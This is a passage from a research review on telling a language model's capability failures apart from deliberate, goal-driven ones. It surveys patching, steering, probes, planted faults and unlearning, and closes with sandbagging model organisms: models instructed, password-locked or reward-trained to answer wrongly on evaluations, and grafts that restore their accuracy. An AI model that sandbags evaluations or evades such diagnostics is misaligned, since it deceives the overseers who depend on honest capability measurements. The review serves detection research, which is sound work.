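| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | −0.75 | 0.69 | −0.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 0.03 | 0.41 | −0.17 |

Only Phi-3.5 and Llama-3 passed the researchers' threshold of 80 percent on the check. In both, the layers that the damage moved most were generally those where patching helped least. However, the correlations with repair are not statistically significant in either model, and because neighboring layers behave alike, each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent layers. The result for Phi-3.5 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own description, in which damage moves this model's early layers most and patching also works best there.

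In the third measure, "repair", most adapters made the models worse. In the three models where the researchers considered the adapter test reliable, the deepest window was the best, but it changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The worst windows lowered accuracy by 5.3 points in Phi-3.5, 6.4 in Llama-3 and 7.8 in Qwen2.5. Labiosa and colleagues attribute this to "cascade disruption", in which an early adapter alters the input to every later layer, including on problems the model was handling well. They conclude that the layers singled out by patching are the worst places for an adapter. This fits Llama-3, but in Phi-3.5 patching worked best in layers 1 to 8, where adapters lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and the worst window for adapters was layers 10 to 14.

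In the invented planet example, the restoration score of 0.6 at layer 24 measures that layer's causal effect. It does not show that the failing and successful runs differ most there, or that training the layer would correct the error.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that locating a fact in a model barely helps predict where an edit will succeed. They used a form of patching to locate 652 facts that the model GPT-J could state correctly, then edited MLP weights at various layers to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the patching result for each fact and layer raised this to 94.8 percent.

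A successful edit is weak evidence that a behavior is located where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) started with 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads that probes had associated with truthfulness. A simple edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads had much less effect. But when the researchers optimized the edit for each set of heads, random heads worked as well as the chosen ones. They also tested 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and five of them each matched the result of tuning across the whole model. An optimized edit can evidently produce a behavior from a location that had no special role in it.

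A small trial of a change may predict the effect of a larger one better than localization does. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that a weak trial intervention predicted the effects of stronger ones well, while localization added little. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), which tried to correct failures of AI agents, found that the depth at which interventions had the most effect did not predict where local editing would work in new model families.

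### Wrong signs in algebra and calculus

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied errors caused by one wrong token. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated the determinant of a four-by-four matrix and got every product right, but wrote a minus where the method requires a plus. It answered 323 instead of 83. The researchers collected 1,528 such errors and 1,725 correct solutions from five models, using determinant and integration-by-parts problems. They replayed each solution up to the token before the sign and examined how the model chose between plus and minus.

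The researchers used the logit lens to measure how far the sign the model wrote led the other sign at each layer. In 70 to 100 percent of errors, depending on the model and task, this lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. It peaked equally late for correct signs, except in Gemma's determinants, where only 36 percent peaked that late. In four of the five models, it also peaked late on plain subtraction problems, which the models almost always got right. As with the miscounted letters, the method may partly explain the late peaks, since the researchers kept only cases with a clear lead at the output. Either way, a late peak hardly distinguishes wrong signs from correct ones, let alone one cause of error from another.

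The late layers worked differently from model to model. In Qwen, layers 75 and 78 pushed toward minus regardless of which sign the model was writing, and layer 77 countered that push when the model wrote a plus. The researchers call layers with a fixed push "stamps", and they also found the layer 78 stamp in the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. In Llama-3.3-70B, layer 79 was an "amplifier", which strengthened whichever sign was already more likely. Every stamp they found favored minus, possibly because mathematical text marks negative results explicitly and usually leaves positive ones unmarked.

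To test whether these layers control the sign, the researchers calculated a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to minus and subtracted it at a few late layers. The table gives the results at the strongest dose.

| Model | Determinant errors peaking late | Minus signs flipped, determinants | Minus signs flipped, integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 54% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 37% |
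| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 81% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 76% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 4% |

On cases held back for the final test, the share of signs flipped ranged from 4 percent in Phi-4 to 93 percent (13 of 14) in Llama on integration. Subtracting a random direction of the same size flipped 1 sign in 923, so the effect was specific to the direction. But how late the sign appeared did not predict whether the researchers could flip it.

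Phi-4 seems hard to steer because it spreads the decision over about 15 layers and makes it by a wide margin, typically 17.8 logits on determinant errors. Removing the contributions of its 15 most influential layers reduced the margin by only 1.34. Agarwal and colleagues' results count against their further suggestion that stamps are easier to steer than amplifiers, because Llama, which they call a pure amplifier, had the highest flip rate of all.

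The intervention also damaged correct answers. At the same dose, it broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs in Llama's determinants but none of 72 correct plus signs, so it removed minus signs whether they were right or wrong. The researchers then copied in the average activation from correct solutions just before the wrong sign, but this repaired almost nothing. These layers appear to process errors and correct answers in the same way, with no separate signal for being wrong.

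### Medical hazards that models miss

A probe that detects the right answer almost perfectly may also do little to help correct the model. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard that called for action. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45 percent), while a probe on its layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

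The researchers tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. They tested the first on Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through labeled medical concepts, and the other three on Qwen. The second method uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break an internal state into many components, few of which should be active at once. The results for the last two methods are from their strongest settings.

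| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Raising hazard features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching along a correction direction | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a "truthfulness" vector | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first method did no better than changing random concepts, which corrected 26 missed hazards and lost 29 detections. The last two methods both add the average difference between the model's internal states for detected and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and the other at layer 23. At a weaker setting, each corrected exactly as many cases as it lost.

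Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. They calculated it by subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC, which is a different kind of quantity, and there are reasons to doubt both figures. They used a keyword search to judge whether the model had flagged a hazard, and the search missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search raised the measured detection rate from 45 to 73 percent. The researchers argue that this does not bias their comparison of methods, but they had used the faulty labels to calculate the correction vectors, so the vectors may partly capture phrasing.

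The probe's task was made easier by the hazardous and harmless cases coming mostly from different sources. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that identified only a case's source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already scored 0.96 on the first layer, so much of its success may reflect wording rather than medical judgment.

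Other readable information has proved more useful. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested eight models on prompts that required them to track which of six items went with which. When a probe read a different answer from the one the model gave, the researchers pushed the model's internal state toward the probe's answer. Accuracy rose in every model, by 17 percentage points on average, although some models lost up to 36 percent of the answers they had got right.

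### Ordinary errors that one change repairs

A single change inside the model can correct some errors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct says 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when the prompt labels the question and answer "Q:" and "A:", but it answers correctly in a simpler format. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) compared the two formats using the logit lens and found that the predictions diverged at layer 25. Copying whole layer states from the successful run into the failing run around that depth produced gibberish. Copying only the attention output at layer 10 corrected the answer, but copying it at layer 9 or 11 did not. Copying in the opposite direction made the successful run fail.

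The error therefore became visible 15 layers after the point where Sandoval could correct it. The repair worked in all 1,000 trials, but the model ran without randomness on the same question, so the trials were close to repetitions of one result. Of five pairs of numbers, only one other pair, 10.9 and 10.11, produced the error, and the repair failed on that pair.

*Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. The researchers looked for questions on which a model ranks the correct option first when they score the options, but writes a wrong answer when it responds directly. They found enough of these failures to study in 27 of 284 combinations of model and task. In six cases, with models from 0.5 to 31 billion parameters, they silenced one MLP and counted how many failures turned into right answers. They did the same with questions that the model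 already answered correctly.

| Model and test | Failures repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, LogiQA | 90.0% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 12B, LogiQA | 85.9% | 12.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, compressed, LogiQA | 83.1% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, PIQA | 87.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Challenge | 67.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pruned, PIQA | 92.0% | 0.0% |

The last case is partly artificial because the researchers created the failure by deleting some of the model's weights. In the others, nobody had planted a fault or given the model a reason to fail. Silencing the attention part of the same layer repaired far fewer failures, between 0 and 36 percent. In a related test, pushing the MLP's output in one direction repaired failures, and pushing it in the opposite direction made healthy runs fail.

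Harmless rewording can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) shifted the output of one attention component in Qwen3-32B toward its value for the original wording. This repaired 13 of 27 failures, while shifts in random directions repaired none in 108 attempts. In a follow-up that also changed the order of the options, it repaired 16 of 37. Most of the rewordings caused a failure in only one order, which suggests a fragile preference rather than a settled aim. Hu and colleagues add that even when the shift repairs an answer, it does not account for the full effect of the rewording.

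### Tracing misaligned answers to internal features

Similar tools can trace behavior that looks more like the pursuit of a bad goal. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes OpenAI's work on two models. One had learned from inaccurate health information and become misaligned on other subjects too. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. The researchers collected 35 pairs of answers from the first model and 148 from the second, each pair consisting of a good and a bad answer to the same prompt.

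They then estimated how much each feature of a sparse autoencoder had contributed to the bad answer. If $a$ is the model's state at a token in the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average state over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g$ the gradient of the loss on the answer (a measure of how improbable the model finds it), the contribution is approximately

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big).$$

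A feature scores high for an answer if it is unusually active and its activity makes that answer more likely. Subtracting a feature's score for the good answer from its score for the bad one shows how much it favored the bad one. The researchers tested the top 100 features by strengthening or weakening each one and having GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many of these features could move a model toward or away from the bad behavior. This method found more such features than choosing them by how much their activity differed between the misaligned model and a normal one.

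The same feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", ranked first in both models. Strengthening it in a normal model increased misaligned answers by 53 percent and undesirable agreement by 40 percent, more than any other feature tested. The feature was most active on heated political writing, and the words most associated with it included "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable".

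This is good evidence about what caused the answers, but it does not identify a goal. A provocative style could lead to both hostile answers and exaggerated agreement without the model pursuing either. The evidence that the model could have done better comes from its behavior, since it sometimes gave a good answer to the same prompt. The method also needs examples of good and bad answers, so people must decide which behavior is misaligned before they search for features. It would also return features if the examples were right and wrong signs in algebra.

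### Whether an easily reversed error was a chosen one

If a small change inside a model turns a wrong answer into a right one, that is partial evidence that the model was holding the answer back. Silencing an MLP adds no information about the question, so if right answers reliably follow, the rest of the model must have been able to produce them. This inference is weaker when researchers add an optimized vector, which may supply the answer itself.

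But a goal failure also requires the model to withhold an answer it is able to give, and the repairs by Li and colleagues are weak evidence of withholding. The failures they repaired would look suspicious to an investigator, because the model ranked the right option first and then wrote something else. Silencing one MLP reversed 68 to 92 percent of these failures. Even if every withheld answer were reversible in this way, the likelihood ratio for withholding would be at most 1/0.68, or about 1.5. A successful reversal would therefore raise a 1 percent chance of withholding to no more than 1.5 percent.

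Reversing an error by steering could be stronger evidence of a withheld answer in a model whose ordinary errors are rarely reversed this way. In Phi-4, steering flipped only about 4 percent of wrong minus signs. If it always reversed a withheld answer, the likelihood ratio could reach 25, which would raise a 1 percent chance of withholding to about 20 percent. But steering also changed only 2 of 306 correct minus signs, so any sign Phi-4 writes is probably hard to change. That might include a deliberately wrong sign, so failure to reverse an error is no evidence that the model was trying its best.

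Interventions can also restore ability in models that researchers have trained to underperform, but that result can identify a motive only if it is much rarer when models make ordinary errors. A repair that leaves most right answers intact is also weak evidence that the silenced component existed to spoil answers, because Li and colleagues silenced MLPs in models with no apparent reason to fail and broke at most 12 percent of right answers.

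## Faults of capability planted in known places

Even when a repair removes an ordinary error, investigators have no independent record of what caused it. Researchers can create one by causing the error themselves. They damage a known part of a working model, then check whether a diagnostic method can find the damage without information about its location. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, inserting small bugs into a program to see whether its tests catch them.

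Researchers also have to test the method on undamaged models, because a method that always reports a fault would find every planted one. Since the researchers broke something the model needs, the resulting errors are capability failures. Planted faults can therefore help researchers measure how often a pattern in the layers appears when a model can't do better, and planted motives can help them measure how often it appears when a model withholds an answer.

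### One broken part per run

In *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures*, Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) used planted faults to train and test DEFault++, a tool that diagnoses faults in transformers. Their seven models had 66 to 125 million parameters. Four were encoders, which classified texts in these tests, and three were decoders, which predict the next token. They compiled 45 root causes in 12 categories from surveys of bugs that developers had met in practice, and wrote 52 code changes to reproduce these causes.

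Seven settings define each planted fault:

$$C = (m, t, u, f, v, \ell, \sigma).$$

Each run contains a single fault and is described by its model, task, damaged unit, fault category, fault variant, affected layers and severity. One fault multiplies the MLP weights in the chosen layers by a constant that depends on the severity. Other faults change the computation but not the weights. For example, one removes part of the mask that hides later tokens from a decoder's attention, and the severity determines how many of them become visible.

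The researchers checked whether each fault had an effect by fine-tuning the model five times with it and five times without it, using matching random seeds. They kept the fault only if performance was worse in all five pairs, which would happen by chance once in 32 tries. About 82 percent of the faults in encoders passed, but only 55 percent of those in decoders, so a broken part often causes no measurable loss of performance. The final collection has 2,778 faulty runs and as many clean ones.

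During each run, DEFault++ records quantities such as attention patterns and the size of weight updates, and condenses them into at least 1,600 numbers. It combines related measurements using a map of how a change in one component can spread to others. The diagnosis then has three tiers:

1. The tool classifies the run as faulty or clean, and stops if it is clean.
2. It assigns a faulty run to a category, such as the attention mask or the MLP.
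3. It compares the run with the average training example of each root cause in that category and picks the nearest.

The table gives F1 scores for combinations of model and task that the tool had not trained on. F1 combines precision, the share of the tool's positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases the tool finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Tier | Encoders | Decoders |
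|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.826 | 0.909 |
| Category | 0.850 | 0.868 |
| Root cause | 0.851 | 0.867 |

The best of four earlier tools scored 0.566 and 0.702 on detection. Based on the precision and recall that Jahan and colleagues report, DEFault++ raised a false alarm on about 21 percent of clean encoder runs and 9 percent of clean decoder runs. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by about 4 in encoders and 10 in decoders. This is much stronger evidence of a fault than late suppression has been of withholding, but telling a broken model from an intact one is an easier problem.

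The root-cause scores probably overstate how accurate DEFault++ is. When the tool attributed a decoder run to a fault in the key-value cache, which stores earlier computations for reuse, it was right only 72 percent of the time. Yet its reported precision for root causes in that category is 100 percent. Both figures can be right only if the root-cause score excludes runs that the tool had already put in the wrong category. If each tier's recall covers only the runs that the previous tier got right, DEFault++ would be correct at every tier for roughly 57 percent of faulty encoder runs and 64 percent of faulty decoder runs.

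DEFault++ also doesn't identify the faulty layer. The researchers recorded which layers they had damaged, but the tool reduces each layer-by-layer measurement to five summary statistics, and its diagnosis includes only a type of component and a cause.

The tool was less successful at finding the causes of real bugs. The researchers reproduced 11 bugs from public code repositories. DEFault++ detected 8, categorized all 8 correctly and found the right cause for 4. One of the three it missed had crashed the program before the tool could measure anything.

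In one success, a software library had merged three weight matrices into one for speed but left the old ones in place. Later fine-tuning adjusted the old matrices, which the model no longer used, so its behavior didn't change. The planted faults with the same label instead froze matrices that the model still used. DEFault++ recognized the real bug because both mechanisms produce almost no updates to the matrices in use. This shared pattern wasn't misleading here because both mechanisms belong under one label, but it would be if one mechanism were an inability and the other a motive.

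### Corrupted training data

Researchers can also plant a fault through training data, without choosing which parts of the model it damages. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili did this in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), using GPT-2 small and sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The right continuation is "Rebecca". Earlier research had identified the circuit, or group of components, that performs this task. Some of its attention heads copy the name that occurs once, others steer the copying heads away from the repeated name, and a few make the right name less likely even when the model gives it.

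The researchers fine-tuned the model on sentences with wrong endings. In one dataset, the last word was a name that appeared nowhere else in the sentence, such as "Stephanie", and in another it was the repeated name, "Mark", instead of the right one, "Rebecca". After five passes through the "Mark" data, the right name's average lead over the repeated one had fallen from 3.55 logits to −11.06. The attention heads that had copied "Rebecca" now copied "Mark", and those that had suppressed "Rebecca" now suppressed "Mark". In the "Stephanie" version, the copying heads lost their ability to copy the right name.

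In both cases the damage was concentrated in the circuit that already did the task, and the model did not develop a new mechanism for suppressing the right name. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanisms within a few passes. Chhabra and colleagues found a similar pattern on a second task, comparing numbers. The concentration was partly to be expected, because they designed the wrong endings to disrupt these heads, and a third corrupted dataset caused no noticeable change. But when they copied each head's attention pattern from a corrupted model into the original one, the heads with the largest effects were mostly in the circuit.

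The corrupted "Stephanie" model is losing an ability, whereas the corrupted "Mark" model has learned to do another task well. Under the broad definition that Shah and colleagues used in 2022, the "Mark" model's errors could count as goal failures. But the damage is in the same circuit in both models, so finding the circuit would not show which kind of failure had occurred. The behavior of the heads is more informative, because the steering heads suppress both names in the "Stephanie" model but have almost no effect in the "Mark" model.

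A damaged circuit can also give the right answer for a while. After three passes through the "Stephanie" data, the model still ranked "Mary" first in a sentence about John and Mary, but its logit of 21.70 was only slightly ahead of the 21.40 for "Elizabeth", a name that wasn't in the sentence.

### From a flipped bit to a wrong answer

Much smaller faults show how an error spreads. Aging chips and particles from space can flip a single bit in a computer's memory or in a calculation. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) simulated such flips, one per trial, in three language models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters on 13 tests.

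The flipped bit changes one number inside a layer. The resulting disturbance may fade or grow as it passes through later layers to the logits. If it changes the output token, the wrong token becomes part of the model's input and may affect every later token.

The damage from a flip depends on which bit it hits. In the 16-bit number format the researchers used, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Flips at that position reduced the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini on a test of yes-or-no questions to 63 percent, while flips at other positions left it above 80 percent.

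The depth of the flip matters less. Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2 percent on ARC, a multiple-choice test, without faults. It scored between 81.3 and 82.2 percent with a flip in one of its first 29 layers, and about 80.3 percent with a flip in one of the last three. Huang and colleagues conclude that later layers correct some of the errors that start earlier, and that too few layers remain to correct errors in the last ones. The correction is only partial, since flips in early layers still lower the score by 3 to 4 points, only 1 or 2 points less than flips in the last layers.

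The type of fault also determines how long it lasts. A flip in an intermediate result disturbs one pass through the layers, and its effect ends there unless it changes a token or the stored context. A flipped weight disturbs every later pass too. Without faults, the models averaged 42.4 percent on a programming test. Flips introduced during prompt processing reduced the average to 40.2 percent when they hit intermediate results and to 38.2 percent when they hit weights.

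A few tokens in a model's long solution can affect the answer much more than the rest. Huang and colleagues took one school math problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token between the 4th and the 64th. Faults at most positions had almost no effect on the answer, but faults at two of them caused wrong answers up to 10 percent of the time. An investigator who examined only the final token could find every layer working normally while processing a mistake made much earlier. The study measured accuracy and did not test whether any diagnostic method could trace a wrong answer back to the flipped bit.

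### Knowledge that was never there

A model that never learned which planet has the shortest day has no broken part to find. Researchers can study this kind of incapacity by removing a subject from the training data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports doing with hazardous biology. The filtered models scored poorly on a multiple-choice test of the subject, possibly because they had seen too few questions in that format. To test this, the researchers gave filtered and unfiltered models practice with the format. Scores were still significantly lower with filtering, which the researchers attribute to "genuine ignorance". The ignorance may be incomplete, since *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that harmless data can also support a harmful task.

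Probes can find signs of things a model never learned, so models built without certain knowledge are a useful check on them. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes an image classifier retrained without one of its ten classes. A linear probe trained on the original labels still recognized 45.1 percent of the images in the missing class, presumably using features the model had learned from the other nine. Without this comparison, someone who probed a model trained to forget the class and got 45 percent might conclude that the knowledge was still there.

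*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) makes the closest comparison of missing knowledge with suppressed knowledge, using invented people and their birthplaces. One version of each model learned the birth cities of 108 people. Another, the never-taught model, learned only 60 of them, so it could not know the other 48. Kaleem then trained copies of the first version to stop giving those 48 cities. In some copies, only the upper layers could change, which guaranteed that the information remained in the lower ones. Other copies could change more freely, under one of two unlearning methods. NPO trains a model away from the unwanted answers, and RMU pushes its internal states at one depth in a random direction.

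The table compares copies of a small Qwen model with the never-taught model. The numbers are AUROC scores across the 48 facts. A score below 0.5 means the suppressed model had lower values than the never-taught one. The ranges in the last two rows for copies with frozen lower layers also include results from GPT-2 small.

| Measure | Lower layers frozen | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
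| Logit lens, peak in the middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the right city at the output | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The answers alone could not distinguish the copies with frozen lower layers from the never-taught model (0.51 to 0.58, depending on the wording and the model), but probes and the logit lens distinguished them well. Probes found little or no difference between the never-taught model and the NPO and RMU copies. Kaleem also retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and measured how much it improved on the other half. The NPO and RMU copies relearned the facts faster than the never-taught model, so a probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the knowledge is absent.

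Late suppression appeared in the copies with frozen lower layers, as the experiment had forced it to. The size of the drop in the right city's score between the middle layers and the output distinguished these copies from the never-taught model with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. But a model can suppress a fact without showing late suppression. NPO lowered the right city's score throughout the network, so little of it was left to drop in the late layers. RMU left a trace in the middle layers but no late drop.

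The one measure that flagged every suppressed copy needs no access to the layers. A model that never learned where someone was born would not be expected to rank the true city below the others. The never-taught Qwen model gave the right city an average log-probability of −11.4, compared with about −70 in the copies with frozen lower layers. General damage can account for part of such a gap, since NPO also lowered the scores of the correct cities for people that no model had learned about. The test also requires a matched never-taught model, which investigators of a deployed model would rarely have.

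Relearning can also be misleading, because it can be slow when knowledge was suppressed as well as when it was absent. *DETER* (2026) suppressed medical knowledge while a model was first learning language. That model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one, while a model with filtered training data needed 0.10 million.

Other researchers lack a comparison model that was never taught the knowledge. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that probes could read the right letter on 67 percent of questions about hazardous knowledge in an original model, and on 32, 33 and 53 percent after three unlearning methods. Guessing would give 25 percent. Without the comparison model, it is hard to tell whether 33 percent reflects leftover knowledge or is what a probe would score on a model that never had it. The type of probe also matters. *Do LLMs Really Forget?*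 (2026) reports that small text generators trained to read the layers of unlearned models could still recover sensitive content, and argues that this may be possible even when a model fails every multiple-choice question.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) considered it too expensive to train a model from scratch without a chosen subject, so in *The Geometry of Ignorance* they compared questions about Harry Potter, which ten models had learned to answer, with questions about invented authors, which none could have learned to answer. They took the model's internal state for each question and subtracted its state for an anonymous version of the same question. In all ten models, the resulting vectors pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter but scattered for the invented authors. One unlearning method left this geometry almost unchanged in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even though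 the model's answers no longer overlapped with the correct ones. Some of the scatter may reflect the variety of subjects, because the Harry Potter questions share one fictional world while the others concern separate people.

Probes can also detect ordinary ignorance. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that probes could separate questions three models could answer from those they couldn't, before the models wrote anything, with scores of 0.89 to 0.95. An investigator could use such a probe to look for wrong answers to questions the model seems able to answer. However, ordinary failures to recall a stored fact might produce the same pattern.

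### Diagnoses without a category for motives

Finding that a model suppresses an answer rather than lacks it doesn't show whether the failure came from goals or capability. Kaleem's copies with frozen lower layers hold the right cities but rarely produce them under any wording in the tests, so their errors are arguably still capability failures. A sandbagging model, by contrast, should be able to answer when it has no reason to fail. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) proposes telling hidden answers from erased ones by checking whether a model internally recognizes the right option among wrong ones, but this wouldn't show why the model didn't give the answer.

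A more basic limitation of DEFault++ is that it can't report sandbagging, because none of its 45 root causes is a motive. In a sandbagging model, the attention mask, the weights and the cache may all work as designed. The tool could correctly classify such a model as free of faults, or it could raise a false alarm and assign the nearest root cause on its list. Adding a motive to the list would require training examples with a known motive, and the tool might then learn to recognize how researchers planted the motive instead of the motive itself.

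Natural incapacity may not resemble the planted faults either. Jahan and colleagues planted one fault per run and left combinations of faults to future work. A flipped bit also appears suddenly, so the model has had no chance to adapt to it. A model that has always been bad at counting letters may have many small weaknesses, each of which would make little difference if repaired alone. A method that finds single planted faults could therefore find nothing in such a model. An investigator who took that as proof that the ability was intact would mistake a capability failure for withholding.

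## Models made to give wrong answers on purpose

Researchers can plant a fault that removes something a model needs, or they can leave the ability in place and give the model a disposition not to use it. The second approach produces a model organism, which is a model given a known behavior so that researchers can test methods for studying that behavior. Model organisms that sandbag, or deliberately underperform, should show what the layers look like when a model could have answered correctly but didn't.

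### Installing the behavior and checking the ability

Researchers install sandbagging in three main ways. They can instruct a model to give wrong answers. They can fine-tune it to answer correctly when a password appears in the prompt and wrongly otherwise, which makes a password-locked model. Or they can use reinforcement learning to reward right answers on ordinary prompts and wrong answers on prompts that mention an evaluation. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) also describes a less direct set-up, in which a model working through files may come across a note indicating that the developers will not deploy it if it does too well on a mathematics test.

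Researchers check that the model still has the ability by removing the reason to fail and asking the same questions again. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) did this in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, using 100 multiple-choice questions about school science on which guessing would score about 25 percent. The table shows three of their versions of Llama-3-8B.

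| What makes the model fail | Accuracy without the reason to fail | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to answer wrongly | 93% | 14% |
| A missing password | 89% | 2% |
| A sentence announcing an evaluation | 91% | 26% |

Each row compares a model with itself, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop. A model that used no information about which answer was right would still pick it about a quarter of the time. The password-locked model picked it only 2 percent of the time, so it must be using that information to avoid the right answer.

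The 26 percent has a different explanation. The researchers had trained that model with rewards, and it gave the same letter for every question whenever the prompt announced an evaluation. So did 10 of the 15 reward-trained models in the study. A model can do this without working out the right answer.

Instructions can have a similar effect. Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, told three small models to underperform deliberately on questions with ten options. Two mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B complied by favoring the middle of the list, choosing E for 32 percent of the questions and F for 26 percent. On physics questions whose right answer was E, the instruction raised its accuracy by 33 percentage points. Accuracy did not fall significantly below chance for any of the 12 combinations of model and subject. However, the two models that mostly ignored the instruction were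 able to avoid right answers. When Cacioli asked them for the least likely option, their accuracy fell as low as 2 and 3 percent.

So only some of these organisms work out the right answer and then override it, and the others need not show late suppression.

### Writing a signal and committing to an answer

In Tan and colleagues' account of sandbagging, early layers write a signal to withhold into the residual stream, and a later layer reads it and commits the model to an answer. The researchers compare the signal to a sticky note on an exam sheet. Erasing it works only after the last time it is written and before the first time it is read, because later layers rewrite a signal that is erased too early, and by the time it has been read the model is already committed to the wrong answer.

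To find the signal, they ran each model on 40 questions in both conditions and averaged its internal states at the last token of the prompt. The difference between the two averages at layer $l$, scaled to length 1, is the sandbagging axis:

$$v_l = \frac{\bar{h}_l^{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_l^{\text{locked}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_l^{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_l^{\text{locked}} \rVert}.$$

The coordinate of a state along this axis, $s_l = h_l^\top v_l$, is a single number. The researchers' correction, a reference graft, changes that number to its average honest value $t_l$ and leaves the rest of the state alone:

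$$h_l \mapsto h_l + (t_l - s_l)\,v_l.$$

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, a related study by the same three researchers (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), reports the coordinate's values in a password-locked version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The coordinate was about −28 without the password and 68 with it, so a graft moves the state by about 96 units along the axis. Accuracy stayed low until the coordinate had moved roughly 61 percent of the way, to about 31, and then rose steeply. Setting the coordinate to zero recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy, because zero is still below that threshold.

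The recovery score $R$ is the share of the lost accuracy that a graft restores. If the model's accuracy is $A_0$ in the locked condition, $A_1$ in the honest condition and $A_g$ in the locked condition with the graft, then

$$R = \frac{A_g - A_0}{A_1 - A_0}.$$

It resembles the restoration score for activation patching, but it counts right answers instead of measuring logits. For the password-locked Llama-3-8B, a graft at layer 15 raised accuracy from 2 to 90 percent, compared with 89 percent in the honest condition:

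$$R = \frac{0.90 - 0.02}{0.89 - 0.02} \approx 1.01.$$

The score is slightly above 1 because the grafted model got one more question right than the honest one.

The sticky-note picture leads to the window rule, which predicts that a graft at a single layer $l$ restores the ability exactly when

$$l_{\text{last write}} \le l \le l_{\text{first commit}}.$$

To apply the rule, the researchers had to estimate both ends of the window. They estimated the last write from the layer that changes the coordinate most. To estimate the commit, they ignored the axis and looked at how the rest of the state groups the questions. They divided the average distance between questions that get the same letter by the average distance between questions that get different letters. This ratio is close to 1 while the state holds no information about the chosen letter, so they used the layer where it drops most sharply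 as the commit.

In the Llama-3-8B run, the write peaked at layer 15 and the commit came near layer 22. Taken literally, these estimates predict that grafts will succeed at layers 15 to 22. A graft at any one of layers 11 to 19 recovered at least 70 percent of the lost accuracy, the researchers' threshold for success. The rule fits this run only roughly, because grafts also worked at layers 11 to 14 and fell short of the threshold at layers 20 to 22.

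Across all three models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), a graft at one layer succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 percent. When the researchers reused the same axes and layers on a second set of science questions, 25 runs succeeded and the median fell to 82 percent. With another kind of lock, no single-layer graft worked.

Two of the failures illustrate the researchers' explanation. In a reward-trained Qwen model, the writes continued to layer 26, past the estimated commit near layer 24. Grafting one layer recovered 44 percent of the lost accuracy, while grafting all the candidate layers recovered 95 percent. In a password-locked Mistral model, writing and committing seemed to happen gradually over the same layers, and grafting all of them recovered only 16 percent.

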